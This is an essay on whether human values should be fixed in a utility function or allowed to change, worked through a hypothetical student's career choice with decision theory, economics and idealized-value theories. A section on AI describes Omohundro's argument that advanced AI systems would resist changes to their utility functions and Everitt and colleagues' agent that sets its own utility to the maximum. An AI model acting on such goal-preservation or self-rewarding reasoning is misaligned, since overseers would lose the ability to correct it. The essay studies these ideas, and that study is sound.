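# Should human values be fixed in a utility function or left to develop through experience?

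## What it means for values to be fixed or to depend on experience

A person's values are the things she cares about for their own sake, such as friendship, music or the relief of suffering, rather than as a means to something else. Values change as people live, and what someone comes to value can depend on which experiences she has and in what order. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, usually works with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that a consistent chooser picks the option with the highest expected number. Philosophers disagree about whether a person should act on a fixed statement of her values or leave room for values she does not yet hold. The same disagreement arises in planning on behalf of people in the far future.

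Mira, a hypothetical student, has been offered places at a conservatory and a medical school and can accept only one. She knows enough musicians and doctors to expect that either training would change what she cares about. The table shows how she rates the two lives now and how she would rate them after each training, on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| | Life as a musician (M) | Life as a doctor (D) |
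|---|---|---|
| Mira now | 5 | 6 |
| Mira after the conservatory | 9 | 2 |
| Mira after medical training | 3 | 8 |

Going by her present ratings, Mira would choose medicine over music by a single point. Ten years later, as a doctor, she rates her life 8 and the music she gave up 3, and she is glad she chose medicine. But if she had gone to the conservatory, she would have been just as sure she had chosen well, rating music 9 and medicine 2. Both changes in her ratings are self-ratifying, meaning that she approves of whichever one has happened, whatever she thought before. This is a reason to wonder how much her later approval proves.

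*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a case similar to Mira's. Aneri must choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and as she is now she would find police work frustrating. She also knows that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace. Police training would probably make her value conformity more, until police work suited her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her as she is now.

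A choice can also change a person's preferences so that she will wish she had chosen differently, whatever she does. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that a person should judge each life by how she would feel about it while leading it. Applied to Mira, this means comparing the musician's 9 with the doctor's 8, which favours the conservatory, against her present preference. Her decision therefore depends a good deal on whose numbers she uses and what the numbers mean.

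### What a utility function measures

Ranking outcomes is easier than measuring how far apart they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain the standard way to measure the gaps. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you can choose between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. You then find the chance of Cardiff at which you would be indifferent between the two. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can read Mira's ratings the same way, with 0 as the worst life she can picture and 10 as the best. Her present 6 for medicine then means that she is indifferent between a certain place at medical school and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the best life and a 40 per cent chance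 of the worst.

The value of any gamble is its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

A coin toss between the two careers is worth 5.5 to Mira as she is now.

Why should anyone value gambles like this? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer that starts from preferences alone. Their theorem concerns a person whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions, or axioms:

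- Completeness: faced with any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

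Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. She need not calculate expected utilities herself, as long as her preferences allow an observer to describe her as maximising expected utility.

The theorem fixes the function only up to a choice of zero and unit. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Pettigrew compares this with temperature. The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale, since 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

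This matters for Mira's table. Multiplying every number on the doctor's scale by 1.2 and adding 0.4 turns her 3 into a 4 and her 8 into a 10. The new numbers represent exactly the same preferences, but the doctor's 10 is now higher than the musician's 9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilities of this kind do not allow comparisons between people without further assumptions, and the same difficulty arises between one person's earlier and later selves. The common scale in Mira's table is therefore a large assumption. Without it, we can only compare numbers within the same row.

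The axioms are open to dispute even at a single moment. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. A reasonable person may be unable to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people live to sixty. Mira may have no settled view on music against medicine, and many philosophers would not call her irrational for it, though most decision theorists require that she could fill in the missing preference without breaking the other axioms. Independence conflicts with the choices many people make in a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices, and many of the people who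 make them see nothing to correct.

### What the theorem leaves out

None of the four axioms refers to time. Each constrains only the preferences a person has when she chooses. Mira now, Mira the musician and Mira the doctor can each satisfy all four axioms, and the theorem then gives each of them a utility function. It gives no reason to think that moving from one function to another is a mistake. It also doesn't determine which function Mira should use, which is the question Pettigrew's book tries to answer.

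The theorem implies that rational people keep their values only if one adds a premise about rationality over time, and that premise is contested. Readers sometimes take the theorem alone as proof. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens sing and then sail home. He expects the song to change what he wants, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. Given what he knows, that is plainly wise. But his later wishes would wreck his earlier plan, and some decision theorists deny that he is rational over the voyage as a whole.

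A second gap is that the theorem starts from a list of outcomes, and the utility function assigns numbers only to outcomes on that list. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that a utility function contains no account of how values change and no way to extend old values to new circumstances. American law, for example, once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, since otherwise any flight across the country could have led to countless trespass suits. Sotala argues that a ranking with "ownership extends upwards without limit" near the top would not have helped anyone reach that decision, because it records what people preferred but not why. A new utility function can be written once the decision is made, but the formalism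 does not explain how to get from the old function to the new one.

### Two meanings of path dependence

Saying that values "depend on the path" whenever history affects what someone wants conflates two different things.

Someone may care how a state of the world came about. Mira wants to become a doctor by passing the examinations and would be ashamed to become one by bribing an official, even if she ended up with the same skills and certificate. Similarly, whether a house is rightfully yours depends on how you got it and how the seller got it. A fixed utility function can represent these distinctions because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the description of an outcome can include the way it came about. Mira can give one number to "doctor by honest work" and a much lower number to "doctor by bribery". Her function then ranges over whole histories instead of end states,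 and it can stay the same all her life. But if any awkward preference becomes consistent once we describe the outcomes finely enough, the theory no longer rules much out.

A person's values are path-dependent if she would have cared about different things had she had other experiences, or the same ones in another order. Let h be the history of Mira's life. If she only cares about her history, one function, U(h), can represent her values by taking that history as its input, but path-dependent values require a family of functions, U_h(x), in which h determines which function she uses to rate an outcome x. The three rows of the table are three members of that family.

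The family of utility functions could perhaps be reduced to a single function if Mira's present utilities already covered entire lives, including the one in which she becomes a musician and loves it, and already gave her later values as much weight as she wishes. Pettigrew raises this objection to his own project. He grants that it would succeed if preferences were fundamental and utilities merely summarised them. But he thinks utilities represent real states of mind, the valuings from which people work out their preferences when they deliberate, so a person really does have different utilities at different times. Either way, I think the objection postpones the problem. It gives one number for each life, but present-day Mira decides how much the musician's 9 counts towards that number, and she wanted to know how much it should count.

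### Kinds of value change

People can change their minds without changing their values. If Mira wanted to be a doctor for the salary and loses interest when she learns what junior doctors earn, only her belief about the pay has changed. Some philosophers suspect that all apparent changes in values are like this, and that people have hidden preferences that never change. Those who think values do change need to explain what such a change consists of.

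The researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. For example, Anna eats meat, then comes to believe that animals matter morally and stops eating it. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who has always valued courage, comes to value compassion too. In refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara at first takes honesty to mean never knowingly saying anything false, and later decides that honesty also means not misleading people with true statements.

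Ammann also proposes that a change in values is genuine only if another outcome was possible. In refining her idea of honesty, Clara might instead have come to care whether people tell the truth gladly or only from duty, or decided that white lies are harmless. If her later view had been inevitable, a critic could say that she had held it in latent form all along. Ammann leaves the exact meaning of "possible" to common sense. She also sets aside behaviour under threat, since a man who obeys a gunman has not adopted the gunman's values.

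Mira passes Ammann's test by construction, because the table shows two directions in which she could go. The test works well for identifying path dependence, but it seems too strict as a test of value change in general. In Pettigrew's example, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a thrill-ride theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but expects that he won't by then. Suppose that ageing takes away everybody's taste for thrills, however they have lived. Erik's change would then be inevitable, so it would fail the test, but it would be odd to conclude that at thirty he already had a latent preference for sitting quietly.

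Her three kinds of value change do not cover everything either. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) says that a society can gain new values, or change what a value means, how much it matters relative to others, or how many people hold it. Shifts in relative importance have no obvious place in Ammann's scheme, and they may be the most common kind. Mira, for example, could leave the conservatory still caring about the sick, but less than she cares about music. On the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which van de Poel summarises, all human beings share ten basic values, so no new value can appear and people differ only in the weight they give to each. If Schwartz is right, Bob already valued compassion and came to give it more weight. Mira would still have a problem, because new weights on old values give her a new utility function, and she has to decide whether to act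 on that one or the old one.

### Five positions

Philosophers have defended at least five answers, and each can be put as advice to Mira.

- Keep values fixed. Mira should choose by the values she has now, which means medicine, and treat any expected change in them as a cost or a risk.
- Extrapolate. She should act on what she would value after an ideal process of learning and reflection. That calls for a fourth row in the table, and nobody has yet filled it in.
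- Weigh present and future selves. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats himself as "a corporate entity, a collective" of selves with different values. Mira should likewise give each of her selves some say, and then has to decide how much.
- Aspire. If she glimpses something in music that she cannot yet properly appreciate, that glimpse can be a good reason to work at becoming someone who does.
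- Keep the question open. She should avoid treating any present list of values as final, and should give some preference to choices that leave room for values she has not yet come across.

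## The case for keeping values fixed

Someone who wants to keep her values fixed can still accept that they are imperfect and that she has more to learn. She can revise her plans whenever she finds out something new about the world. But she refuses to let her basic concerns change unless she can justify the change by what she cares about now. Those who agree with her argue that a later self with different concerns would do worse by her present values, and that people who keep changing their minds end up worse off. Some economists go further and doubt that people's basic values change at all.

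### Judging a changed self by present values

The usual illustration is a story about Gandhi. In the version told by erratio, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. He refuses because he does not want his future self to do things he finds unacceptable today. Promising him that he would feel no guilt afterwards would not help, because the lack of guilt is what makes the pill dangerous. erratio asks whether anything could change his mind, such as being the only person able to kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. Perhaps that would, but he would then be taking the pill to save lives, which he already cares about.

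The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) applied the same reasoning to machines in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function from modification, whatever its goals. Let u be an agent's present utility function and v the one it would have after some change. The changed agent will pick the option that v ranks highest. If u also ranks that option highest, the change does no harm. Otherwise, the option scores lower on u than the one the unchanged agent would have picked. Other things being equal, then, a changed successor can at best do as well by u as an unchanged one. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

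Suppose Mira can take a summer music course before she decides, and both places will still be available in September. She now rates medicine 6 and music 5, so without the course she will choose medicine. She knows the course would give her the tastes of a conservatory graduate, who rates music 9 and medicine 2, so she would then choose music. By her present ratings, that is one point worse, so she should refuse the course even if it is free. The graduate's 9 does not count, because it reflects values Mira does not have now.

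Other considerations can outweigh that loss. If the course had only a 30 per cent chance of changing Mira, and a summer of playing were worth half a point in itself, taking it would be worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.5 = 6.2, and she should go. The argument also gives her no reason to keep her exact ratings. Medical training would change them too, but as a doctor she would still make the same choice between the two lives, so she loses nothing by her present ratings.

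In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's informal argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have next. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future.

- A realistic agent predicts that its later selves will act on whatever function they then have, but it scores the results by its present function. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal plan, its later selves will also act optimally by the original function.
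- A hedonistic agent scores each stage of the future by the function it will have at that stage. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives the maximum score to everything.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function but overlooks the effect that a new function would have on its behaviour. It is indifferent between changing and staying the same, so it may ruin itself by accident.

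Their example is a chess-playing program that discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic program would use the bug and then have no reason to play well. A realistic one would not use it, because a successor that assigns maximum utility to every move would win fewer games.

The hedonistic agent may be the best argument for fixed values. If Mira ought to choose whichever life she will approve of most, she should prefer taking a pill that makes her rate any life at 10 to pursuing either career. Bykvist, who would have her choose by her later ratings, needs some further reason for her to refuse the pill. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a similar case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a person has a spouse called Sam, friends, and a devotion to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace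 all of these, immediately and at no cost, with a single desire to know more about the world. Most people would probably refuse it for Sam's sake, however satisfied they expected to be afterwards.

However, the theorems do not settle which agent Mira should resemble. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's success by its original utility function, and they acknowledge that the realistic agent's good results are "nearly tautological" by that measure. Mira did not know which self's utility function to use, whereas the realistic agent is defined to use its original one. Anyone who thinks her later selves should have a say of their own will reject that choice.

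*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a further assumption, that the utility function does not itself favour a change. Many people don't meet it, because they want to become wiser or braver, or to love things that now leave them cold. If Mira gives two extra points to a life in which she comes to love an art as musicians do, then the summer course leads to 5 + 2 = 7, and by her own present numbers she should take it. She can fulfil that wish only by letting some of her other values change.

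Even an agent with no such wish may do better by changing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to better satisfy its current one. This is most likely when other agents can observe the change and will treat the agent better for it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that acquires a real taste for revenge and lets its enemies know, so that they leave it alone. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that a system that had become very poor might accept payment for modifying its goals to promote a marketer's products.

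Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not neglecting the means to any of its goals. The objection works well for someone who gradually loses interest in chess, because she never fails to play while she still wants to. It seems less convincing for Gandhi, who still cares about his future victims when he would have to swallow the pill.

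Gandhi's story also makes the argument look more widely persuasive than it is. On Omohundro's account, a chess robot would resist being made to play draughts as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. The reasoning is the same as Gandhi's, but a person who refused to learn draughts for fear of enjoying it would seem narrow-minded. Gandhi cares about what happens to other people, and killing them would harm them just as much if he no longer minded. The chess player probably cares about chess because she enjoys it, so she would lose little if she came to enjoy another game as much.

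How strongly Mira should avoid the music course therefore depends on why she values medicine at 6. If she wants sick people to recover, she has a good reason to protect her present values, because sick people will still need doctors after she has lost interest in helping them. If she mainly expects to enjoy the work, the prospect of enjoying music more gives her little reason to avoid the course.

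### Paying to change one's mind

Changing one's mind can also leave a person worse off. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) found that a person who makes the best plan she can today will generally not follow it later, even if everything turns out as she expected.

Suppose a student counts this week's pleasures and pains in full and those of every later week at half. Revising for an exam would take 6 points of effort and bring 10 points of relief the week after. If she considers revising next week, she halves both figures, gets −3 + 5 = 2, and plans to do it. When next week arrives, the effort counts in full, so she gets −6 + 5 = −1 and puts it off. If she had instead multiplied each figure by 0.9 for every week of delay, she would have got −5.4 + 8.1 = 2.7 when planning and −6 + 9 = 3 when the week arrived, and she would have kept to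 her plan. Strotz proved that, in his model, plans are sure to stay consistent only when the weight on a benefit t periods away is kᵗ for some constant k.

The student still minds the effort and wants the relief exactly as much as before. Only the timing has changed, so her values have not changed in the sense that concerns Mira. When economists speak of changing utility functions, they often mean cases like hers, and Shefrin (2025) gives procrastination as a standard example. But Strotz described two ways of coping that are just as useful to someone who expects her values themselves to change.

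One strategy is precommitment, which means removing some of one's future options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz begins his paper with Ulysses at the mast, and his modern examples include Christmas savings clubs and joining the army. The alternative is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one will actually carry out. Without a rope, Ulysses could not count on hearing the song and then sailing home, so he would have to stop his own ears with wax, as he stopped his crew's, or take another route.

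These strategies matter for a common worry about changing preferences, that they leave a person open to exploitation. Omohundro defines exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by one's own values. His simplest case is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives round in circles without ever getting anywhere better. Those preferences break the transitivity axiom at a single moment. Mira's never do, yet she can suffer the same kind of loss over a few months:

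1. In June she holds a conservatory place. She prefers medicine, 6 to 5, and pays a £100 fee to exchange it for a place at medical school.
2. She spends the summer playing in an orchestra and comes to rate music 9 and medicine 2.
3. In September she pays another £100 to change back.

Mira is now back where she started, but £200 poorer. In both June and September, she would have preferred to have the conservatory place and the money. A dealer who knew about the orchestra could have sold her both exchanges.

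Suppose, however, that Mira knows in June how the orchestra will change her values, and that she counts £1,000 as one point. If she pays for the exchange, she will reverse it in September and end up with music and £200 less, which is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 by her June ratings. If she does nothing, she will have music and all her money, worth 5. So she does nothing, which is known as consistent planning, and the dealer earns nothing. She could also precommit if the medical school agreed to hold her to her place for a further fee. The exchange would then be worth 6 − 0.1 minus the fee, so by her June ratings she should pay any fee below £900. In September, though, she would rate the life she was bound to at 2, and she might disagree with that decision.

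In practice she would know only roughly how likely her values are to change. Suppose the exchange is open only in June. Paying for it is worth 5.9 if her values stay the same and 4.8 if they change, while doing nothing is worth 5. She should therefore pay unless the chance of a change is above about 82 per cent. If she pays at any lower chance, she knowingly risks wasting £200, but this is no more irrational than buying a ticket for an open-air concert that rain may spoil.

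The argument from exploitation therefore applies to changes that Mira fails to foresee or judges too unlikely. Even then, the problem may be her forecast rather than the change itself. A trader who buys shares after one report and sells them at a loss after the next also loses money and ends up back where he began, but that is no reason for traders to keep their beliefs fixed. The argument still supports a modest kind of stability. Someone whose values swing back and forth will keep paying to undo earlier choices, and someone who can't tell what will change her values should be careful about commitments that are hard to reverse.

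Strotz did not conclude that people should keep their tastes fixed. He thought that people precommit less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to have more choice later. He also suggested that parental teaching and social pressure sometimes make a child's plans consistent by changing one of her tastes, the way she discounts the future.

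### Fixed preferences behind changing tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defended fixed values without warning against change. They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. One of their test cases was economist Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become.

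In their model people do not value the goods they buy for their own sake. They value things that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. A listener spends time on music in order to appreciate it. Write Q for the musical appreciation she enjoys and Z for everything else she produces. Her utility function is then

U(Q, Z)

and it never changes. She produces appreciation from the time she gives to music, t, and from her trained capacity for it, S, which Stigler and Becker treat as a kind of capital:

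Q = f(t, S)

More time and more capital both increase appreciation, and capital also makes each extra hour more productive. Her capital in year j depends on how much music she appreciated in earlier years and on her education and other skills, E:

Sⱼ = h(Qⱼ₋₁, Qⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

Listening now therefore makes later listening more rewarding. It remains to work out what one more unit of appreciation costs her:

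price = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour brings, and A is the value of the time that today's appreciation will save her later.

Suppose Mira values an hour at £12. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, which also trains her ear and so saves her £3 worth of time later. A unit therefore costs her £12 − £3 = £9. Ten years later, an hour brings her three units, so each costs £4, less whatever small saving is still to come. She now enjoys more units for the same reason that she would eat more strawberries if they became cheaper. She need not spend more time listening. If she used to enjoy six units a week and now enjoys twelve, her listening has fallen from six hours to four.

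Heroin works the other way round in the model, because each dose reduces users' capacity to produce the euphoria they want, which raises its price. They end up with less euphoria, but if they are unwilling to give up much of it as its price rises, they will take more heroin. Stigler and Becker infer that taxes and prison sentences for dealers would have relatively little effect on how much addicts use, while taxing a beneficial habit such as music would reduce that habit much more.

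If the same account applies to Mira, a single utility function produces all three rows of her table, and the rows differ because training gives her different capacities. The musician's 9 and the doctor's 8 are then on one scale, without the large assumption that a common scale seemed to require, and the conservatory is the better choice. On this account, her present 5 for music was a poor forecast made with an untrained ear. So a defender of fixed values who argues that values stay constant beneath apparent changes cannot also advise Mira against the conservatory on the grounds that it would change her values, since on this account it would change only what she can appreciate.

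A related view is that people gradually find out what they have liked all along. The handbook chapter *Demand* sets Stigler and Becker's theory beside "learning by consuming", an account from the economists Louis Lévy-Garboua and Claude Montmarquette in which people discover their tastes by trying things. Suppose Mira thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she is a musical person, who would rate the musician's life 8, and a 60 per cent chance that she is not, and would rate it 3. Her 5 for music is the average, 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3. If a summer course would tell her which she is, she could then choose music at 8 if she is musical and medicine at 6 if she is not. The expected value of taking the course is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8, which is 0.8 more than choosing medicine now, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.8 of a point to attend. In the earlier case, where the course would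 change her values, she should have refused it even if she had to give up nothing to attend.

Mira's decision about the course therefore depends on whether it would teach her what she already values or change what she values. A partial test is whether she expects her ratings to move in a particular direction. If she were only learning about a fixed utility function, and forecast sensibly, her current rating of music would equal the average of the ratings she might end up with. If she expected a higher rating, she would have raised it already. But she expects the conservatory to raise it from 5 to 9 and medical training to lower it to 3, so at least some of the change she expects is a change in her values. Few people know their future tastes well enough for the test to be decisive, but it does rule out treating every change in taste as a discovery.

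### Objections to hidden constancy

It is suspiciously easy to explain a change in behaviour by a hidden preference that stayed the same. A column in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence. If a man liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year, most people would say that his taste had changed, but Stigler and Becker would say that his "consumption capital" had changed. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) later described two basic stocks of capital, personal capital for past experience and social capital for the influence of other people. Each addition lets the theory fit more behaviour and makes it harder to imagine a case that would count against it. Ammann makes a similar point about a man called Garry, who comes to love poetry. One can always insist that Garry wanted pleasure from the start and has found a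 new way to get it, but this doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz.

Stigler and Becker partly foresaw the complaint. They conceded that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its predictions, such as the contrast between taxing heroin and taxing music. This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it gives less support to the claim that tastes are really constant, because a theory of changing tastes can make the same predictions. Substituting the second equation of their model into the first gives U(f(t, S), Z). Viewed as a function of listening time t, it changes with S, which depends on the listener's history, so it is one of the history-dependent functions U_h. Stigler and Becker themselves note that one could equally say that exposure raises the marginal utility of time spent on music.

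Mira therefore cannot tell from the mathematics whether her values would stay the same at the conservatory. They would if she values appreciation, but not if she values the hours at the piano. The model is still useful as a reminder that an experience may change only her skills, her information or how easily she can get what she already wants. She should check for this before concluding that it would change what she cares about.

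Ammann's main argument against hidden constancy is that people cannot have held a latent attitude to something they had no way of representing. Nobody is born with concepts for everything they will encounter. When people meet something they had no concept for and form an attitude to it, their values have therefore changed. New methods of contraception, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and women's rights that people had not faced before in that form. Artificial wombs, if anyone builds them, may do the same for parenthood.

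A defender of fixed values can reply that a general principle may cover cases its holder has never imagined. Someone who cares about suffering does not need a new value to object to a new way of causing it. That seems right, so a judgment about something new does not by itself prove that a person's values have changed. But general principles often leave much open. Ammann describes a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace, and the early feeling fits either outcome. If later experience decides between them, then whatever stayed constant in the child was not specific enough to serve as a utility function. Some broad concerns may still last a lifetime, and Ammann allows that some values are more hardwired than others.

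It is also unclear what a person would have to protect to keep her values. Omohundro thinks that a system should represent its utility function explicitly and safeguard it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents, including humans, have no single utility function, and that evolution has instead spread valuing across a vast number of mechanisms throughout the body that serve as proxies for survival and reproduction. This does not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which makes no assumption about how the brain produces preferences, but it does make Omohundro's advice hard for a person to follow. An engineer could store a machine's utility function in a file and restrict access to it, but Mira has no such file. Her values may shift when she makes new friends, falls ill or has a child. To keep them as they are, she would have to choose her company, work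 and habits with great care, without knowing which of these her values depend on.

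## The case for acting on what people would value after ideal reflection

Mira cannot protect her present values very well, and some of them may not be worth protecting. She has never worked a night shift or played to an empty hall, so her ratings of 6 for medicine and 5 for music are partly guesses. Perhaps she should act on the ratings she would give if she knew everything relevant about both lives and had thought about them carefully. These are her extrapolated values, and they would fill the missing fourth row of her table.

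### What a well-informed adviser would want

People often want things only because they are ignorant or confused. One remedy is to define a person's good as what they would want if they were fully informed, which philosophers call a full-information account. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, traces this approach to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Richard Brandt gave a psychological version in 1979, counting a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

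Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. Asking what the informed version would want for herself goes wrong, because her needs are different. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a version of her who already knew everything would have no wish to look it up. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels unwell and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so it would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want his actual self to want water or clear soda instead.

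The general idea, as David Lewis put it in *Dispositional theories of value*, is roughly that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He pointed out that one then has to say which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The word "because" separates this view from an older one. James Griffin, whom Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, held that it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable, valuable or good. If Griffin is right, better information would help Mira find out which life is better. Under idealizing subjectivism, there is no such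 independent fact for her to find out, because her informed attitudes are what make one life better for her.

Carlsmith lists eight people whose present attitudes seem to be in error:

- Alfred wants to make his puppy happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that aliens built as a prank.
- Betty feels passionately about a cause and would drop it if she realised that she was trying to impress a friend.
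- Cindy wants to raise people's average welfare and would switch to total welfare if she learned where her view leads.
- Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives but would rather buy a grand piano. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away.
- Ernesto, trapped under a boulder, must cut off his hand to live and can't bring himself to want to.
- Francene's preferences among three holiday cities run in a circle, like those of Omohundro's driver, and she keeps paying to swap her tickets.
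- Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child. He also sees no moral difference between the two cases.
- Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't.

Alfred and Lonnie are both mistaken about how to get what they want. Lonnie, for example, wants to feel better, but milk won't help. Correcting these mistakes wouldn't change either man's basic concerns, and even a strict defender of fixed values would approve. In the other cases, somebody has to decide which part of the person to side with. Vividly imagining a dying child moves Denny one way, and an hour at the piano might move him back. Carlsmith suspects that the theory appeals to readers partly because they have cases like Alfred's in mind. It also has to be convincing in cases like Denny's, and Mira's choice is much closer to Denny's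 than to Alfred's.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He wanted to know what goal to give a superintelligent AI, and he distrusted every proposal to give it a short list of moral principles. Suppose, he wrote, that human concerns could be added up in a utility function:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

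A programmer who wrote ten commandments would at best copy the first ten terms, and copy them roughly. The AI would then act with total disregard for the other 235, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky, who did not think that human psychology really runs on utility functions, proposed that the AI should instead predict what people would want under better conditions. He described these in eight phrases:

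- "Knew more": Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a sense in which Fred wants box B.
- "Thought faster": someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would see a simpler way and prefer it.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, when really he hates Steve. But he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.
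- "Had grown up farther together": people shape one another, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if humanity's course depends on decisions it has yet to make, the AI should leave options open and wait.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a slight and confused preference of 60 per cent.
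- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": the AI should leave out desires that a person would not want it to count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the process may rewrite itself or give way to something else.

Some predictions of this kind deserve more trust than others, and Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures. Spread is the range of things a person might turn out to want, as when she has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would not want a banana if given one but would complain if denied one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to her as she is now. She would readily agree with a prediction at a short distance, need long education and argument to accept one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible. Mira's future has spread but no muddle, because she will be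 glad of whichever career she takes. Bykvist's example of someone who will regret their choice whether they marry or stay single is a case of muddle.

Yudkowsky wanted our distant selves to have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote descendants, or our own unimaginably changed selves, would attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. He wrote that this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In Mira's case, a warning that she would bitterly regret selling her violin should count even if she can't yet see why, but an instruction to devote her life to an art form she finds meaningless should have to meet a much higher standard. The asymmetry makes sense because steering into a narrow set of futures gives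 up far more possibilities than ruling out such a set.

Before finishing the essay, however, Yudkowsky reconsidered where this rule belonged. If every change needed wide agreement, people might never replace the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved the rule to a list of optional features of a "Nice Place to Live", and would keep it in the starting design only if it didn't hinder improvements.

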